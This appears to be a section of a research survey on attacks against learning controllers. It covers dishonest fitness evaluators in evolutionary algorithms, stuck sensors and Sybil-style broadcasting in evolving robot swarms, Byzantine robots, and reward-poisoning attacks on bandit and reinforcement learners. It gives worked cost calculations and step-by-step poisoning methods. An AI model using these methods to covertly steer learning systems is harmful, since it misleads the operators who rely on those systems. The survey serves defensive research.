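Cotta (2023), in *On the Performance of Evolutionary Algorithms with Unreliable Fitness Information*, tested what dishonest evaluators do to an ordinary population. In his model, a central program sends candidates out to other computers for scoring, and each request has a probability p of returning a false score. The same candidate may get different false scores on different occasions. Cotta defines two kinds of dishonest evaluator:

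- A randomizer returns a score unrelated to the candidate, in practice the true score of some earlier candidate. It represents a computer whose owner wants credit without doing the work.
- An inverter turns the scale upside down. It returns f_max − (f(x) − f_min), where f(x) is the candidate's true score and f_max and f_min are the highest and lowest scores so far. It represents someone who wants to mislead the search.

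If scores so far range from 35 to 90, the inverter reports a candidate worth 89 as 36, and one worth 40 as 85.

Cotta ran an elitist algorithm with a population of 100 on 100-bit OneMax and LeadingOnes. It chose parents by binary tournaments, in which the higher-scoring of two candidates wins. He did 50 runs of one million evaluations for each setting, and varied p from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.05. The results he presents are for the inverter.

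On OneMax, the quality of the best solution barely changed except at extreme error rates. Cotta notes that an earlier study found much the same for evaluators like the randomizer. On LeadingOnes, the algorithm no longer consistently reached the optimum at any p above zero, and its results became much worse as p increased.

A short calculation shows why the population can withstand so many inverted scores on OneMax. Suppose the true scores of two candidates in a tournament are both in the upper half of the range seen so far, and each score is inverted with probability p. An inverted score falls in the lower half, so it loses to a correct one, and if both scores are inverted, the worse candidate wins. The better candidate therefore wins exactly when its own score is correct, which has probability 1 − p. At p = 0.3 it wins 70 per cent of the time, so selection still favours better candidates.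 At p = 0.45 it wins 55 per cent of the time, and at p = 0.5 both candidates are equally likely to win.

The inverter is more dangerous on LeadingOnes than on OneMax, because a single mutation can turn a very good string into a terrible one. If the best score so far is 60 and the lowest is 0, mutating the first bit of the best string produces an offspring with a true score of 0, which the inverter changes to 60. On OneMax, the same mutation would lower the true score by one point, and the inverter would give the offspring a very low false score. Late in a OneMax run, there would rarely be a bad candidate for the inverter to promote.

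Even on OneMax, the false scores made the search much slower. In Cotta's experiments, the algorithm needed up to nearly ten times as many evaluations to get within a given distance of the optimum at the higher error rates as it did without false scores, and at some of those rates it never got close. The population also stayed much more varied than normal, which Cotta attributes to "impostors", poor candidates that survive because of false scores.

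The mild effect on OneMax quality would be less reassuring for a controller that learns in use. Cotta measures the best true fitness among all candidates the algorithm generated. An experimenter can look this up, but the algorithm has only the measured scores, so it may have discarded its best candidate or be unable to distinguish it from a worse one with a false score. His inverter also never returns a score above the highest so far, so it cannot produce an unbeatable score that would block all later candidates.

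### What the convergence proofs promise

Much of the research on dishonest evaluators comes from volunteer computing, in which members of the public lend their computers to a project. Some volunteers cheat to collect the rewards without doing the work. *Convergence Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms in the Presence of Crash-Faults and Cheaters* (Muszynski, Varrette, Bouvry and colleagues, 2012) gave the first formal analysis of how this affects evolution. In its model, a computer can crash, losing data and part of the computation, or cheat by altering the output of some or all of the tasks. The paper includes a proof that evolution can still converge under such faults.

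Muszynski (2015), in *Cheating-Tolerance of Parallel and Distributed Evolutionary Algorithms in Desktop Grids*, extended this to proofs of convergence and non-convergence towards valid solutions, first for a (1+1) algorithm and then for populations. He found that the selection mechanism is crucial.

In the (1+1) algorithm, the effect of a false score depends on whether selection re-evaluates the current candidate. If it never does, one unbeatable false score can stop the algorithm from ever reaching the optimum. If it does, the algorithm will eventually reach the optimum, provided that some evaluations are uncorrupted and mutation can produce any string. But the next false score may make it leave again, and an algorithm that doesn't stay at the optimum is not much use as a controller.

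A proof of convergence also does not by itself show how fast an algorithm converges. Cotta's tenfold increase in effort is compatible with eventual convergence, but Montanier and Bredeche's robot had time for only about 300 trials.

The structure of the population may also offer protection. In a cellular evolutionary algorithm, candidates sit on a grid and breed only with their neighbours, so a false high score has to spread step by step. In *Distributed Cellular Evolutionary Algorithms in a Byzantine Environment*, Muszynski, Varrette and colleagues (2015) tested a distributed version on a set of standard problems and found it resilient to cheating. Cotta cites this study for his comparison with the randomizer. Its results are more encouraging than his own on LeadingOnes, probably largely because the attackers differ. A volunteer who invents scores to save effort has no reason to favour bad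 candidates, whereas the inverter does so systematically.

An attacker may also do more damage by tampering with the connections between computers than by falsifying scores. Muszynski studied a system in which each computer evolves a candidate with the help of its neighbours and keeps finding new ones through a gossip protocol, in which computers regularly swap information about their neighbours. He gave conditions for convergence and showed that cheaters can affect the evolution only by tampering with these connections. He then designed an attack that splits the network, and very few unsophisticated cheaters were enough to defeat the protocol. His thesis also proposes countermeasures.

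### Corrupted candidates

Attackers can also alter the candidates themselves. If someone changes a controller's weights after its trial, the altered controller keeps the original's score. *Distributed Evolutionary Algorithms with Adversarial Corruption* (Aboutaib and Sutton, 2025) analyses attacks on candidates in transit. In its model, a central computer sends the parent to λ workers, each worker returns an offspring, and an adversary with a limited budget corrupts some of the returned offspring.

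OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a software vendor's summary of the work, describes three adversaries that differ in what they know, called Directional Choice, Uniform Choice and Uniform Flip. The Directional Choice adversary knows the whole fitness function and can pick the most damaging changes. The other two corrupt candidates at random.

Aboutaib and Sutton proved upper limits on how much the attacks can slow down the elitist (1+λ) algorithm on OneMax. The limits depend on the population size, the number of compromised workers and the adversary's budget. They also proved that some adversaries can prevent the non-elitist (1,λ) algorithm from solving OneMax efficiently.

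The (1,λ) algorithm is more vulnerable than the (1+λ) algorithm, which can keep the parent if every offspring is worse. The (1,λ) algorithm discards its parent every generation, so it needs at least one good offspring each time to avoid losing fitness. Suppose it has ten workers and a 100-bit string, and 37 per cent of offspring are exact copies of the parent. The chance that none of the ten is a copy is about 1 per cent. If an adversary ruins the offspring from three workers, the chance that none of the other seven is a copy is about 4 per cent. Ignoring the few offspring that improve on the parent, the algorithm would then lose fitness about four times as often.

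Their experiments on MaxCut gave the opposite result. MaxCut is the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. On this problem, the (1,λ) algorithm was more robust to corruption than the (1+λ) algorithm, and it sometimes performed better with weak corruption than with no adversary.

A likely explanation is that MaxCut has many local optima, solutions that no small change can improve even though better ones exist. An elitist algorithm can get stuck on one, and a corrupted offspring may move a non-elitist algorithm off it. Sudholt proved that random noise can help in a similar way. On a class of rugged functions called Hurdle, a simple hill climber almost certainly fails when its scores are accurate, but noise blurs the small peaks enough for the climber to follow the overall slope to the top.

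## Robots that measure their own fitness and exchange controllers

Most of the algorithms described so far have a central program that holds the candidates and compares their scores. In embodied evolution, a group of robots evolves without one. Each robot runs its own copy of the algorithm, scores its controller from its own sensors, and passes the controller's parameters, called the genome, to robots it meets.

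Bredeche and colleagues describe a general loop in which a robot drives with its current controller and tracks its performance, such as the number of objects it has collected. When another robot comes near, the two can exchange genomes, sometimes with scores, and each stores what it receives. After a set time, or when its energy runs low, the robot picks parents from the stored genomes, mutates or combines them, and switches to the resulting controller.

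Nobody outside the group of robots checks their fitness scores. Some algorithms, such as Montanier and Bredeche's, re-evaluate promising controllers to account for lucky and unlucky trials. Others rely on many robots running similar genomes at the same time, so that good and bad luck even out.

### mEDEA, which has no fitness score

The algorithm mEDEA (minimal Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation) does without an explicit fitness measure. Steyven (2017), in *A Closer Look at Adaptation Mechanisms in Simulated Environment-Driven Evolutionary Swarm Robotics*, sets out its steps:

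1. The robot uses its genome as the weights of a neural network and drives for a fixed number of time steps, called a generation.
2. As it drives, it transmits the genome to any robot within range. It also stores one copy of each different genome it receives.
3. At the end of the generation it deletes its own genome, picks one from the store at random, adds small random numbers to the weights, and empties the store.
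4. If the store was empty, the robot stands still until a passing robot sends it a genome.

A genome spreads if it makes robots meet many others. In Steyven's simulations, the robots also need energy. They use one unit per time step and regain energy by driving over tokens on the floor. A robot that runs out of energy stops moving and transmitting.

mEDEA has no fitness score, so a faulty sensor cannot inflate one. Each robot's energy level is an input to its neural network, so a false reading could change how the robot drives, but the robot would still have to reach others to spread its genome.

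Poor genomes can still spread by luck. Steyven gives the example of a robot that circles in a corner, avoiding tokens and other robots. A better robot exploring the arena passes the corner and exchanges genomes with the circling robot. If the explorer then picks the circling robot's genome, that genome is now in a busier part of the arena, where many more robots may receive it.

### A variant that adds fitness

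Hart, Steyven and Paechter (2015), in *Improving Survivability in Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Algorithms through Explicit Relative Fitness*, let each robot compare its energy balance with those of its neighbours. The balance δ (delta) is zero when a genome takes control. It falls by 1 at each time step and rises by 100 for each token. The robot's fitness is

f = (δ − m) / s,

where m is the mean balance of the robots in range and s is the standard deviation of their balances.

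A robot can send this number along with its genome, so that receivers can choose by score instead of at random, or use it to decide how often or how far to transmit. In one version, the robot transmits at each time step with probability p = f/2, limited to between 0 and 1. In another, it always transmits, but over a distance proportional to √p, so the area it covers is proportional to p.

Steyven reports results for 100 simulated robots over 500 generations, with 30 runs per setting. Both transmission rules left the swarm with more energy and more active robots than plain mEDEA. Choosing stored genomes by score also helped, except when robots took the better of two random genomes, which made no significant difference. Always taking the highest-scoring genome worked better than merely favouring high scores. All the robots had accurate energy readings.

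### How a stuck gauge spreads a controller

Suppose five such robots stay within range of one another, and each calculates its balance from a battery gauge. After 600 time steps, the four healthy robots have collected three to five tokens each and have balances of −300, −200, −200 and −100. The fifth has a poor controller and has collected nothing, so its true balance is −600 and it should not transmit. But its gauge is stuck at the starting level, so it calculates a balance of 0. The other four balances have a mean of −200 and a standard deviation of about 71, which gives the faulty robot a fitness of 2.8, so it transmits at every step.

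The false balance also makes the healthy robots transmit less, because they use it in their own calculations. If the fifth robot reported its balance accurately, the best healthy robot would transmit with a probability of 69 per cent at each step. With the false report, the probability drops to 34 per cent, and the two robots at −200 stop transmitting. The best robot will still pass on its genome in any encounter that lasts more than a few steps, since the receiver needs only one copy.

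The damage is greater if robots attach their scores to their genomes and receivers always take the genome with the highest score. All four healthy robots then switch to the poor controller. The faulty robot has to switch too, because mEDEA robots delete their own genomes. It takes the best controller it received from the others.

In the next generation, the four healthy robots collect nothing, and their gauges show it. The faulty robot now has the good controller and again reports the highest score, so the other four take that controller back. Without mutation or visits from other robots, the group would alternate between good and bad generations as long as the gauge was stuck.

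The false score comes from the robot's body, so it applies to whatever controller the robot is running. This weakens selection but, unlike Cotta's inverter, doesn't systematically favour bad controllers. Bredeche and colleagues also describe algorithms in which each robot keeps its own population of controllers. The effect would last longer in these, because a poor controller could stay on the faulty robot with its false score and spread to every robot that came near.

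A gauge stuck at the starting level does harm only while the healthy robots use more energy than they gather. Once they gather more than they use, the faulty robot's balance of 0 is below average and the others ignore its controllers. An attacker can raise a robot's balance by 100 each time they make it register a token that doesn't exist, but false tokens supply no energy. In Hart and colleagues' simulations, a robot starts each generation with 1,200 units of energy, so one that collects nothing stops after 1,200 of the 1,500 time steps.

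### What re-scoring by the receiver would stop

A receiving robot could test each new controller and use only the score it measures itself. How well this works depends on what the sender falsified.

If only the sender's fitness score is false, re-scoring solves the problem, because the receiver does not use the sender's score. In the five-robot example, each healthy robot would test the poor controller and record that it collects nothing. Re-scoring does not solve the problem if a false signal reaches both robots, as when a lamp affects every infrared sensor in the room.

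Re-scoring a received controller takes time, and the robot may drive badly during the trial. At fourteen seconds per trial, as in Montanier and Bredeche's experiment, testing nine controllers would take about two minutes. An onboard simulator would be faster, but O'Dowd, Winfield and Studley warn in *The Distributed Co-Evolution of an Embodied Simulator and Controller* that simulated scores can be wrong because the simulator differs from the real world.

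A sender can also falsify the genome, for example by attaching a score measured on one set of weights to a different set. Re-scoring would expose a controller that drives badly, but it would expose a backdoor only if the attacker's chosen conditions occurred during the trial.

An attacker can spread its genome by broadcasting excessively, without falsifying any data. In Steyven's version of mEDEA, sending the same genome repeatedly gives no advantage, because the receiver stores it only once. But the attacker could transmit over a greater distance, or change the weights slightly each time so that every copy counts as new. A robot choosing at random from nine genomes sent by honest neighbours and eleven near-copies sent by an attacker will pick one of the attacker's 55 per cent of the time.

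Re-scoring would reject the near-copies if they performed badly, but the robot would have to test twenty controllers instead of nine. Near-copies that performed reasonably well could still crowd out other genomes and leave the swarm with less variety to adapt from. The robot could accept only one genome per sender, but then the attacker might pretend to be several robots, which security researchers call a Sybil attack.

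### The missing experiment, and PADEX

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment with falsified scores, genomes or transmissions in a group of robots evolving its controllers during operation. The effects described above follow from the algorithms, but they appear not to have been measured.

Bredeche and colleagues describe embodied evolution as comparatively robust because the group continues to function if some robots break down. But a robot that breaks down completely also stops transmitting, while one with a stuck gauge keeps transmitting.

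*Explainable AI Based Diagnosis of Poisoning Attacks in Evolutionary Swarms* (Asadi, Rădulescu and Nowé, 2025) is the closest study and introduces a diagnostic method called PADEX. In its simulation, drones form coalitions to observe points of interest. They start with random choices and revise them according to profit, which depends on what each member contributes. Drones that view a point from different angles earn more, but adding too many drones raises costs without adding profit.

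Asadi and colleagues solved this game for 10,000 random starting configurations. They then trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict the best coalition from the drones' positions. Its accuracy was about 91 per cent. Next they added false position data to the training set, at levels from 10 to 40 per cent in steps of 5. At 40 per cent, accuracy fell to 63 per cent and the predicted coalitions were less efficient.

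To diagnose the poisoning, they used SHAP, which calculates how much each input (here, the drones' coordinates) contributed to a prediction. They compared the average contributions in the clean and poisoned models over 100 samples. The difference was statistically significant at 30 per cent poisoning (p = 0.0005) and 40 per cent (p = 0.0007), but not at 20 per cent (p = 0.26).

Asadi and colleagues conclude that inefficient cooperation can be identified once more than 10 per cent of the data is poisoned. But the test at 20 per cent gives little support for using SHAP at such low levels, so an attacker who falsified a fifth of the data might go unnoticed.

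The experiment poisoned the training data of the random forest that stands in for the evolutionary process. It didn't poison a live evolutionary run, so it doesn't show how false data would affect selection among the drones. The method also needs a clean model for comparison. A swarm that evolves in an unfamiliar place may never have one, and its controllers are supposed to change.

### Swarms with malicious members

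Researchers have done much more work on malicious robots in swarms that do not evolve. In *Swarm attack*, for example, Primiero, Tuci and colleagues (2018) altered messages between simulated agents that were trying to agree on the majority opinion, which hindered agreement. Their defence adjusted how readily agents changed opinion when new messages contradicted or supported their current one, without trying to identify the attackers. It worked well under several conditions.

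Other defences use a blockchain, a record that the robots maintain jointly and no single robot can rewrite. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, tested one with 24 physical robots that had to estimate what share of a floor's tiles were white. The correct answer was 25 per cent, and up to nine Byzantine robots always reported zero.

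Each robot paid a deposit in digital tokens to submit an estimate. A program on the blockchain rewarded estimates close to the swarm's current one and rejected outliers, so the Byzantine robots eventually ran out of tokens and could no longer report. Even with nine Byzantine robots, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. A plain average of the reports would have been off by about 9.4 points.

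The robots in this experiment moved at random under a fixed program. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) shows that a smarter attacker can get past the outlier filter. The filter accepts any estimate within 10 percentage points of the mean, so the attackers report about 9 points below it. If a third of the robots do this and the swarm averages the latest reports, the estimate settles at 20.5 per cent instead of 25. If more than about 53 per cent do it, the mean falls more than 10 points below the honest reports and the filter starts to reject them.

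Zakir and colleagues replaced the filter with voting. Each robot lists the members it suspects, and the swarm expels any robot that appears on at least half of the lists. New robots cannot vote until they have contributed enough valid estimates. In one simulated experiment, two more Byzantine robots joined whenever the swarm expelled a robot. When newcomers had to contribute ten estimates before voting, the Byzantine share rose to as much as 80 per cent, then fell below 33 per cent after new attackers stopped arriving. When one estimate was enough, the attackers took over and voted out honest robots. Swarm size changed in similar ways in runs with physical robots.

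The voting also expelled some honest robots under the stricter rule, partly because white tiles lay in clusters and honest estimates varied. This would be a bigger problem in an evolving swarm. Zakir and colleagues' robots all estimate the same quantity, so a large disagreement is suspicious, whereas evolving robots run different controllers and differ in true fitness. A filter that rejects unusually high scores could therefore reject the improvements that evolution needs.

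Checking a claim directly avoids this problem. In *A Generic Framework for Byzantine-tolerant Consensus Achievement in Robot Swarms*, Zhao, Pacheco and colleagues simulated 15 robots searching for food. When one robot reported a location, others drove there to check and then voted, with tokens at stake. One to five malicious robots did not reduce accuracy, but the swarm had to make more measurements than with two simpler methods. The defence assumes that coordinated attackers never control more than a third of the tokens.

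This resembles re-scoring a received controller, but Zhao and colleagues' robots followed fixed, hand-written rules. A food source is also in the same place for every robot, whereas a controller's fitness depends partly on the body that runs it. A robot with worn wheels might fail to reproduce another robot's score even if both report honestly.

The robots in *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024) learn, but not by evolution. Each robot trains a model on its own data, and the swarm combines these into a shared model. A blockchain program limits the harm from Byzantine robots. This is difficult because other robots cannot easily judge a model without the private data used to train it. Evolving robots can at least test a received controller by driving with it.

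A swarm that identifies a malicious member can exclude it. In *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025), robots spread out to cover an area while one of them tries to keep a target region to itself. Once the others ignore its position, they cover the whole area, including the target. In an evolving swarm, exclusion would stop the malicious robot from sending more controllers, but its earlier ones and their descendants would still be running on other robots. Bredeche and colleagues note that embodied evolution produces a family tree of genomes. The tree could show which controllers to remove if the robots had kept reliable records of where each genome came from.

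## Poisoned rewards in online reinforcement learning

Evolutionary algorithms score a whole controller in each trial, whereas reinforcement learning evaluates individual actions by their rewards. An attacker who alters those rewards can therefore steer the learner by making some actions look worse than they are.

### A choice between two routes

The simplest bandit problem has two options with unknown average rewards. Suppose a network controller sends each burst of data by route A or route B and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for delivery speed. Route A averages 0.8 and route B averages 0.5. An attacker who can read the traffic on B wants the controller to use B.

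The controller follows UCB1, a standard bandit rule. In round t it calculates

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

for each route, where n is the number of times it has tried that route, and takes the route with the higher total. The square root is the bonus for rarely tried options.

Whenever the controller tries A, the attacker subtracts 0.6 from the reward before the controller receives it. If A's true rewards all lie between 0.6 and 1, the false ones lie between 0 and 0.4, so none looks impossible. A now seems to average 0.2, so the controller rates B higher, which is correct given the data it received.

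The attacker pays only when the controller tries A. That becomes unlikely once twice A's bonus is smaller than the apparent gap between the routes, Δ = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Setting 2√(2 ln T / n) equal to Δ gives

n = 8 ln T / Δ².

For T = 1,000,000 rounds this is 8 × 13.8 / 0.09, or about 1,230. It is the main term of the standard upper bound on the expected number of tries, so roughly 1,230 alterations are enough, with a total change of about 740. The controller then uses the worse route in more than 99.8 per cent of rounds and loses about 300,000 in reward. Ten million rounds would take about 200 more alterations.

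Raising B's rewards would require a far larger total change. To make B appear to yield 0.9, the attacker would have to add 0.4 nearly every time the controller used B, and the more successful the attack, the more often that would be. Over a million rounds, the additions would total about 400,000.

The attacker doesn't need to know the true averages either. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, analysed an attacker who estimates them from the observed rewards. Each time the learner tries an option other than the target, the attacker subtracts just enough from the reward to keep that option's average a margin below the target's. The total amount subtracted grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. In simulations with two options and ten million rounds, a UCB learner under attack chose the worse option in all but 2 rounds, compared with only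 156 rounds when there was no attack.

### When rewards have limits

The rewards in those simulations had no lower limit, so the attacker could get most of the effect from a few very low rewards near the start. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) describes an attack whose total change to the rewards grows only with √(log T).

Many real rewards have a minimum and a maximum. For example, a delivery either succeeds or fails, and a battery can't be less than empty. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies rewards between 0 and 1. Its attacker reports 0 whenever the learner tries anything but the target. On the two routes, this would require less total change to the rewards than subtracting 0.6. The apparent gap widens to 0.5, the bound falls to about 440 tries of A, and the total change is about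 350.

The floor is an obstacle when the target's rewards are close to it. If B averaged 0.05, the gap could be at most 0.05, and the bound would rise to about 44,000 tries. If B averaged 0, lowering A's rewards could never make B look better than A.

These limits also prevent an attacker from succeeding by changing a single reward. Rangi and colleagues proved that, in a long enough run of T rounds, their version of UCB tries every option at least ln(T/2) times whatever rewards it receives. In a million rounds, that is about 13 times. A successful attack on it must therefore change the rewards by a total of at least order log T.

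An attacker who cannot alter genuine rewards may still be able to add false records, for instance where a controller learns from a log that many machines write to. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025), the attacker waits until the learner has tried an unwanted option a set number of times, then adds a batch of records that give it the lowest valid reward. The batch pulls the option's average reward below that of the option the attacker wants chosen. It also shrinks the unwanted option's exploration bonus, because the learner counts the false records as tries.

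Zeng and colleagues tested this on a learner choosing among ten films, with rewards based on real ratings and the least popular film as the target. At a million rounds, the learner chose the target 99.68 per cent of the time. The figure was only 0.02 per cent when the attacker added the same number of false records at random times, so the attack depended on timing. The proof requires the lowest valid reward to be below the target's average by some margin.

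Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, removed that requirement for an attacker who plants records before the learner starts work and has no access afterwards. If the target's average is clearly above the floor, the number of records needed is of order K log T, where K is the number of options. If the average is at the floor or very close to it, the number is of order

T^(2/3) × (K log T)^(1/3).

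The attacker then also has to plant enough top scores for the target to keep its average up as genuine low rewards come in. These top scores make up about two thirds of the false records in the smallest attack that works. For two options, a million rounds, rewards from 0 to 1 and a noise level of 0.5, the formulas give about 59,000 false records for a target whose average reward is 0. About 120 are enough if the attacker can be confident that the target's average is 0.5 or more.

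### Making a learner follow a chosen policy

Most controllers also have to consider how an action changes what happens next. Theorists model this as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the expected reward and the chance of each possible next state. A policy assigns an action to every state. The attacker wants the learner to end up following a particular policy, called the target policy.

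The attack cost is usually the total change in rewards,

C = Σ |reported reward − true reward|,

summed over every step of every episode. An attack succeeds if the learner follows the target policy in all but a vanishing share of T episodes, while the cost per episode also shrinks towards zero. The attacker must therefore leave the rewards for target actions alone, at least in the long run. The learner will be taking those actions almost all the time, so any regular change to them would add up in proportion to T.

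An attacker who can set rewards to any value can make any policy look best by making every other action look terrible. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this works without any knowledge of the environment or the learning algorithm. The total manipulation required is of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, against any learner whose losses would grow at about that rate without an attack.

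If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, an attacker cannot make a learner adopt some target policies. Suppose a robot's episodes have two steps. At a junction it goes left into a corridor or right into a charging bay, then takes one action there. The attacker wants it to go left. The target actions give rewards of 0.2 for going left, 0.1 in the corridor and 0.9 in the bay, and the attacker doesn't change these rewards.

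| First step | Lowest possible reward at the junction | Reward for the next target action | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Left (target) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Right | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Even if the attacker reports 0 for going right, the robot does better by going right. If rewards could be negative, a report of −1 would lower the total for going right to −0.1, and the attack would work.

Rangi and colleagues showed that an attacker who can also change the robot's commands can avoid the limit. Whenever the robot chooses an action that the attacker doesn't want, the attacker substitutes the target action and reports a reward of 0. At the junction, the robot would choose to go right, end up in the corridor, and learn that going right earns no reward and leads somewhere poor. The total tampering is also of order √T. The attacker needs no knowledge of the environment, but must have access to both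 the reward channel and the command channel.

### A cap on each change

The attacker may be limited in how much it can change each reward, for example because larger changes would set off an alarm. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) analysed how such a limit affects Q-learning. This algorithm keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay.

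If no alteration exceeds Δ, the errors in the Q-values eventually stay within Δ/(1 − γ), because an attacker can add at most Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ and so on. The learner therefore ends up with the correct policy if

Δ < (1 − γ) × g / 2,

where g is the smallest gap, over all states, between the true Q-value of the best action and that of the next best. Zhang and colleagues also proved that an attacker can force the target policy if Δ exceeds (1 + γ)/2 times the largest gap the attack has to overcome.

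Suppose all these gaps equal 1 and γ is 0.9. The learner is then safe if each change is below 0.05, and the attacker can succeed if it can make changes of more than 0.95. Neither result covers the range in between. With γ = 0, where only the immediate reward counts, both thresholds are half the gap. For the two network routes that would be 0.15, since lowering A by slightly more than 0.15 and raising B by the same amount would reverse their order.

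Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good and bad actions differ widely. Multiplying every reward by ten would widen the gap but give no extra protection if the attacker's changes also grew tenfold, as they would if the false signal entered at a sensor.

They also compared attackers who can see the learner's Q-values with attackers who follow a fixed rule for each state and action. With a fixed rule, the number of steps an attack takes may grow exponentially with the number of states, because the attacker has to wait for the learner to reach distant states by chance. An attacker who sees the Q-values can use false rewards to lead the learner to those states and deal with them one at a time. The number of steps then grows only polynomially if the attacker targets few states and can change the rewards by a large enough amount.

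### A test for which policies an attacker can force

The thresholds for Q-learning treat every state and action separately. Larger problems need a way to generalise, and the simplest is a linear model. In a linear Markov decision process, a few numbers called features describe each combination of state and action. The expected reward and the probability of each next state are both weighted sums of these features.

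Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, gave an exact condition for this class. The attacker looks for false reward weights that satisfy

Q†(s, target action) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε

for every other action a, in every state s that the target policy visits. Here Q† is the Q-value under the false rewards. The false weights must leave the target policy's own rewards unchanged in those states and stay within a size limit. Let ε* be the largest margin ε that the attacker can achieve, which a standard optimisation program can calculate. The target policy is attackable at a cost that grows more slowly than T if and only if ε* is greater than zero.

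A robot with three speeds shows why the attacker may fail. Suppose its reward is a straight-line function of speed, with 0.2 for slow, 0.4 for medium and 0.6 for fast. An attacker who wants it to go slowly can keep the slow reward at 0.2 and change the slope so that the rewards for medium and fast fall to 0.1 and 0. An attacker who wants medium speed has to keep the medium reward at 0.4. An upward slope then puts the fast reward above 0.4, a downward slope puts the slow reward above 0.4, and a flat line makes all three equal. The best possible margin between medium and the higher of the other two rewards is therefore zero, so the attack fails.

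The protection comes from the learner's use of the linear structure. If the robot instead learned a separate value for each speed, the attacker could lower the rewards for slow and fast independently. Under the theorem, a target is attackable only if the attack works on every learner whose average loss shrinks to zero. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues therefore needed only one resistant learner to prove a target robust, and they used a standard algorithm called LSVI-UCB. Other learners may still be vulnerable even if a target is robust in this sense.

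The condition also lets the attacker falsify rewards in the bay, a freedom it lacked at the junction. A robot that has learned to always go left never visits the bay, so the attacker only has to falsify rewards there during the robot's occasional visits while it is still learning. Reporting the bay's reward as 0 makes going left look better. But if the robot slips into the bay in one episode out of ten even when it tries to go left, the attacker would have to falsify about 100,000 rewards in a million episodes. Rangi and colleagues' own example of an impossible target remains impossible under the new condition, with a margin of −0.1.

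Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the condition on three simulated control tasks. They trained a neural network to find features that made each task approximately linear. Training is partly random, so different runs on the same task produced different features, some vulnerable and others robust according to the condition. They collected 100 of each kind for every task and ran attacks for up to 20,000 episodes, trying to make the controller climb the wrong hill, run backwards, or hold a pendulum out sideways, depending on the task.

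| Task | Vulnerable cases in which the learner adopted the target behaviour | Robust cases in which it did not |
|---|---:|---:|
| Half-Cheetah (running) | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar (climbing) | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum (balancing) | 97% | 93% |

The test predicted the outcome well, but 7 to 12 per cent of the cases classified as robust still ended with the behaviour the attacker wanted. Each prediction also applies only to a particular set of learned features. Because the same task could be classified as either robust or vulnerable, a designer can't use a single robust result to certify the physical system.

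Those guarantees assume an attacker who knows the environment. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues designed a two-stage attack for an attacker who does not. The attacker first steers the learner towards the target policy with false rewards, including for target actions. The attacker then uses the resulting data to estimate how large a penalty the other actions need, and mainly penalises those. Under several further conditions, the total tampering is of order T^(3/4), where T is the number of episodes. For a million episodes, that is about 32,000 before constants. Rangi and colleagues' √T would be 1,000, but their reward-only attack needs unbounded rewards, whereas this one keeps rewards between 0 and 1. The T^(3/4) result is also proved only for learners that build a model of the environment and plan optimistically with it.

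### Choosing when to attack

Deep reinforcement learners usually collect a batch of experience, update a neural network, and then collect the next batch with the new policy. An attacker with a limited budget has to decide whether to falsify each batch without seeing the later ones. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020) proposed an early solution in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*. They described it as the first practical poisoning method for deep learners that adjust a policy directly.

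For each batch, the attacker works through these steps:

1. Find the most harmful alteration within the limit for one batch.
2. Calculate the policy that the learner would reach from the true batch, and the one it would reach from the altered batch.
3. Measure how much the two policies differ.
4. Send the altered batch if this difference ranks high enough among all those measured so far.

The required rank depends on the remaining budget. For example, with 40 updates and 10 attacks left, the attacker attacks if the difference is in the top quarter. The attacker trains a separate network to predict future reward and uses it to judge which alterations are harmful. This network can be more accurate than the victim's because the attacker sees the true data.

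Sun and colleagues tested the method on four learning algorithms and five simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to running on legs, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. In almost all cases, it reduced the learners' rewards more than making the same alterations at random times did. Altering rewards in random directions often did little and sometimes helped the learner. In two of the tasks, the attack could also teach a learner to keep choosing "right". The attack still worked, though less well, when the attacker had to guess the learner's current policy.

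The attacker in these tests knew which learning algorithm the victim used and had to simulate an update for every batch, which takes considerable computing power. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that poisoning would be harder in practice.

### Learning despite false rewards

A simple defence is to discard unusual rewards. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026) simulated such a filter for a controller that steers a reflecting radio surface. But they assumed that the first ten rewards were clean and tested only one type of attack, so their result provides little evidence of how well the filter would work against an attacker who starts early or makes small changes.

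Corruption-robust learners take a different approach. They accept that some rewards may be false and limit the resulting loss according to the total corruption C. Rangi and colleagues cite a guarantee for one such algorithm, BARBAR-RL:

regret = Õ(√T + C²).

Regret is the reward lost compared with always following the best policy, and Õ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The guarantee holds even if the attacker sees each action before altering the reward.

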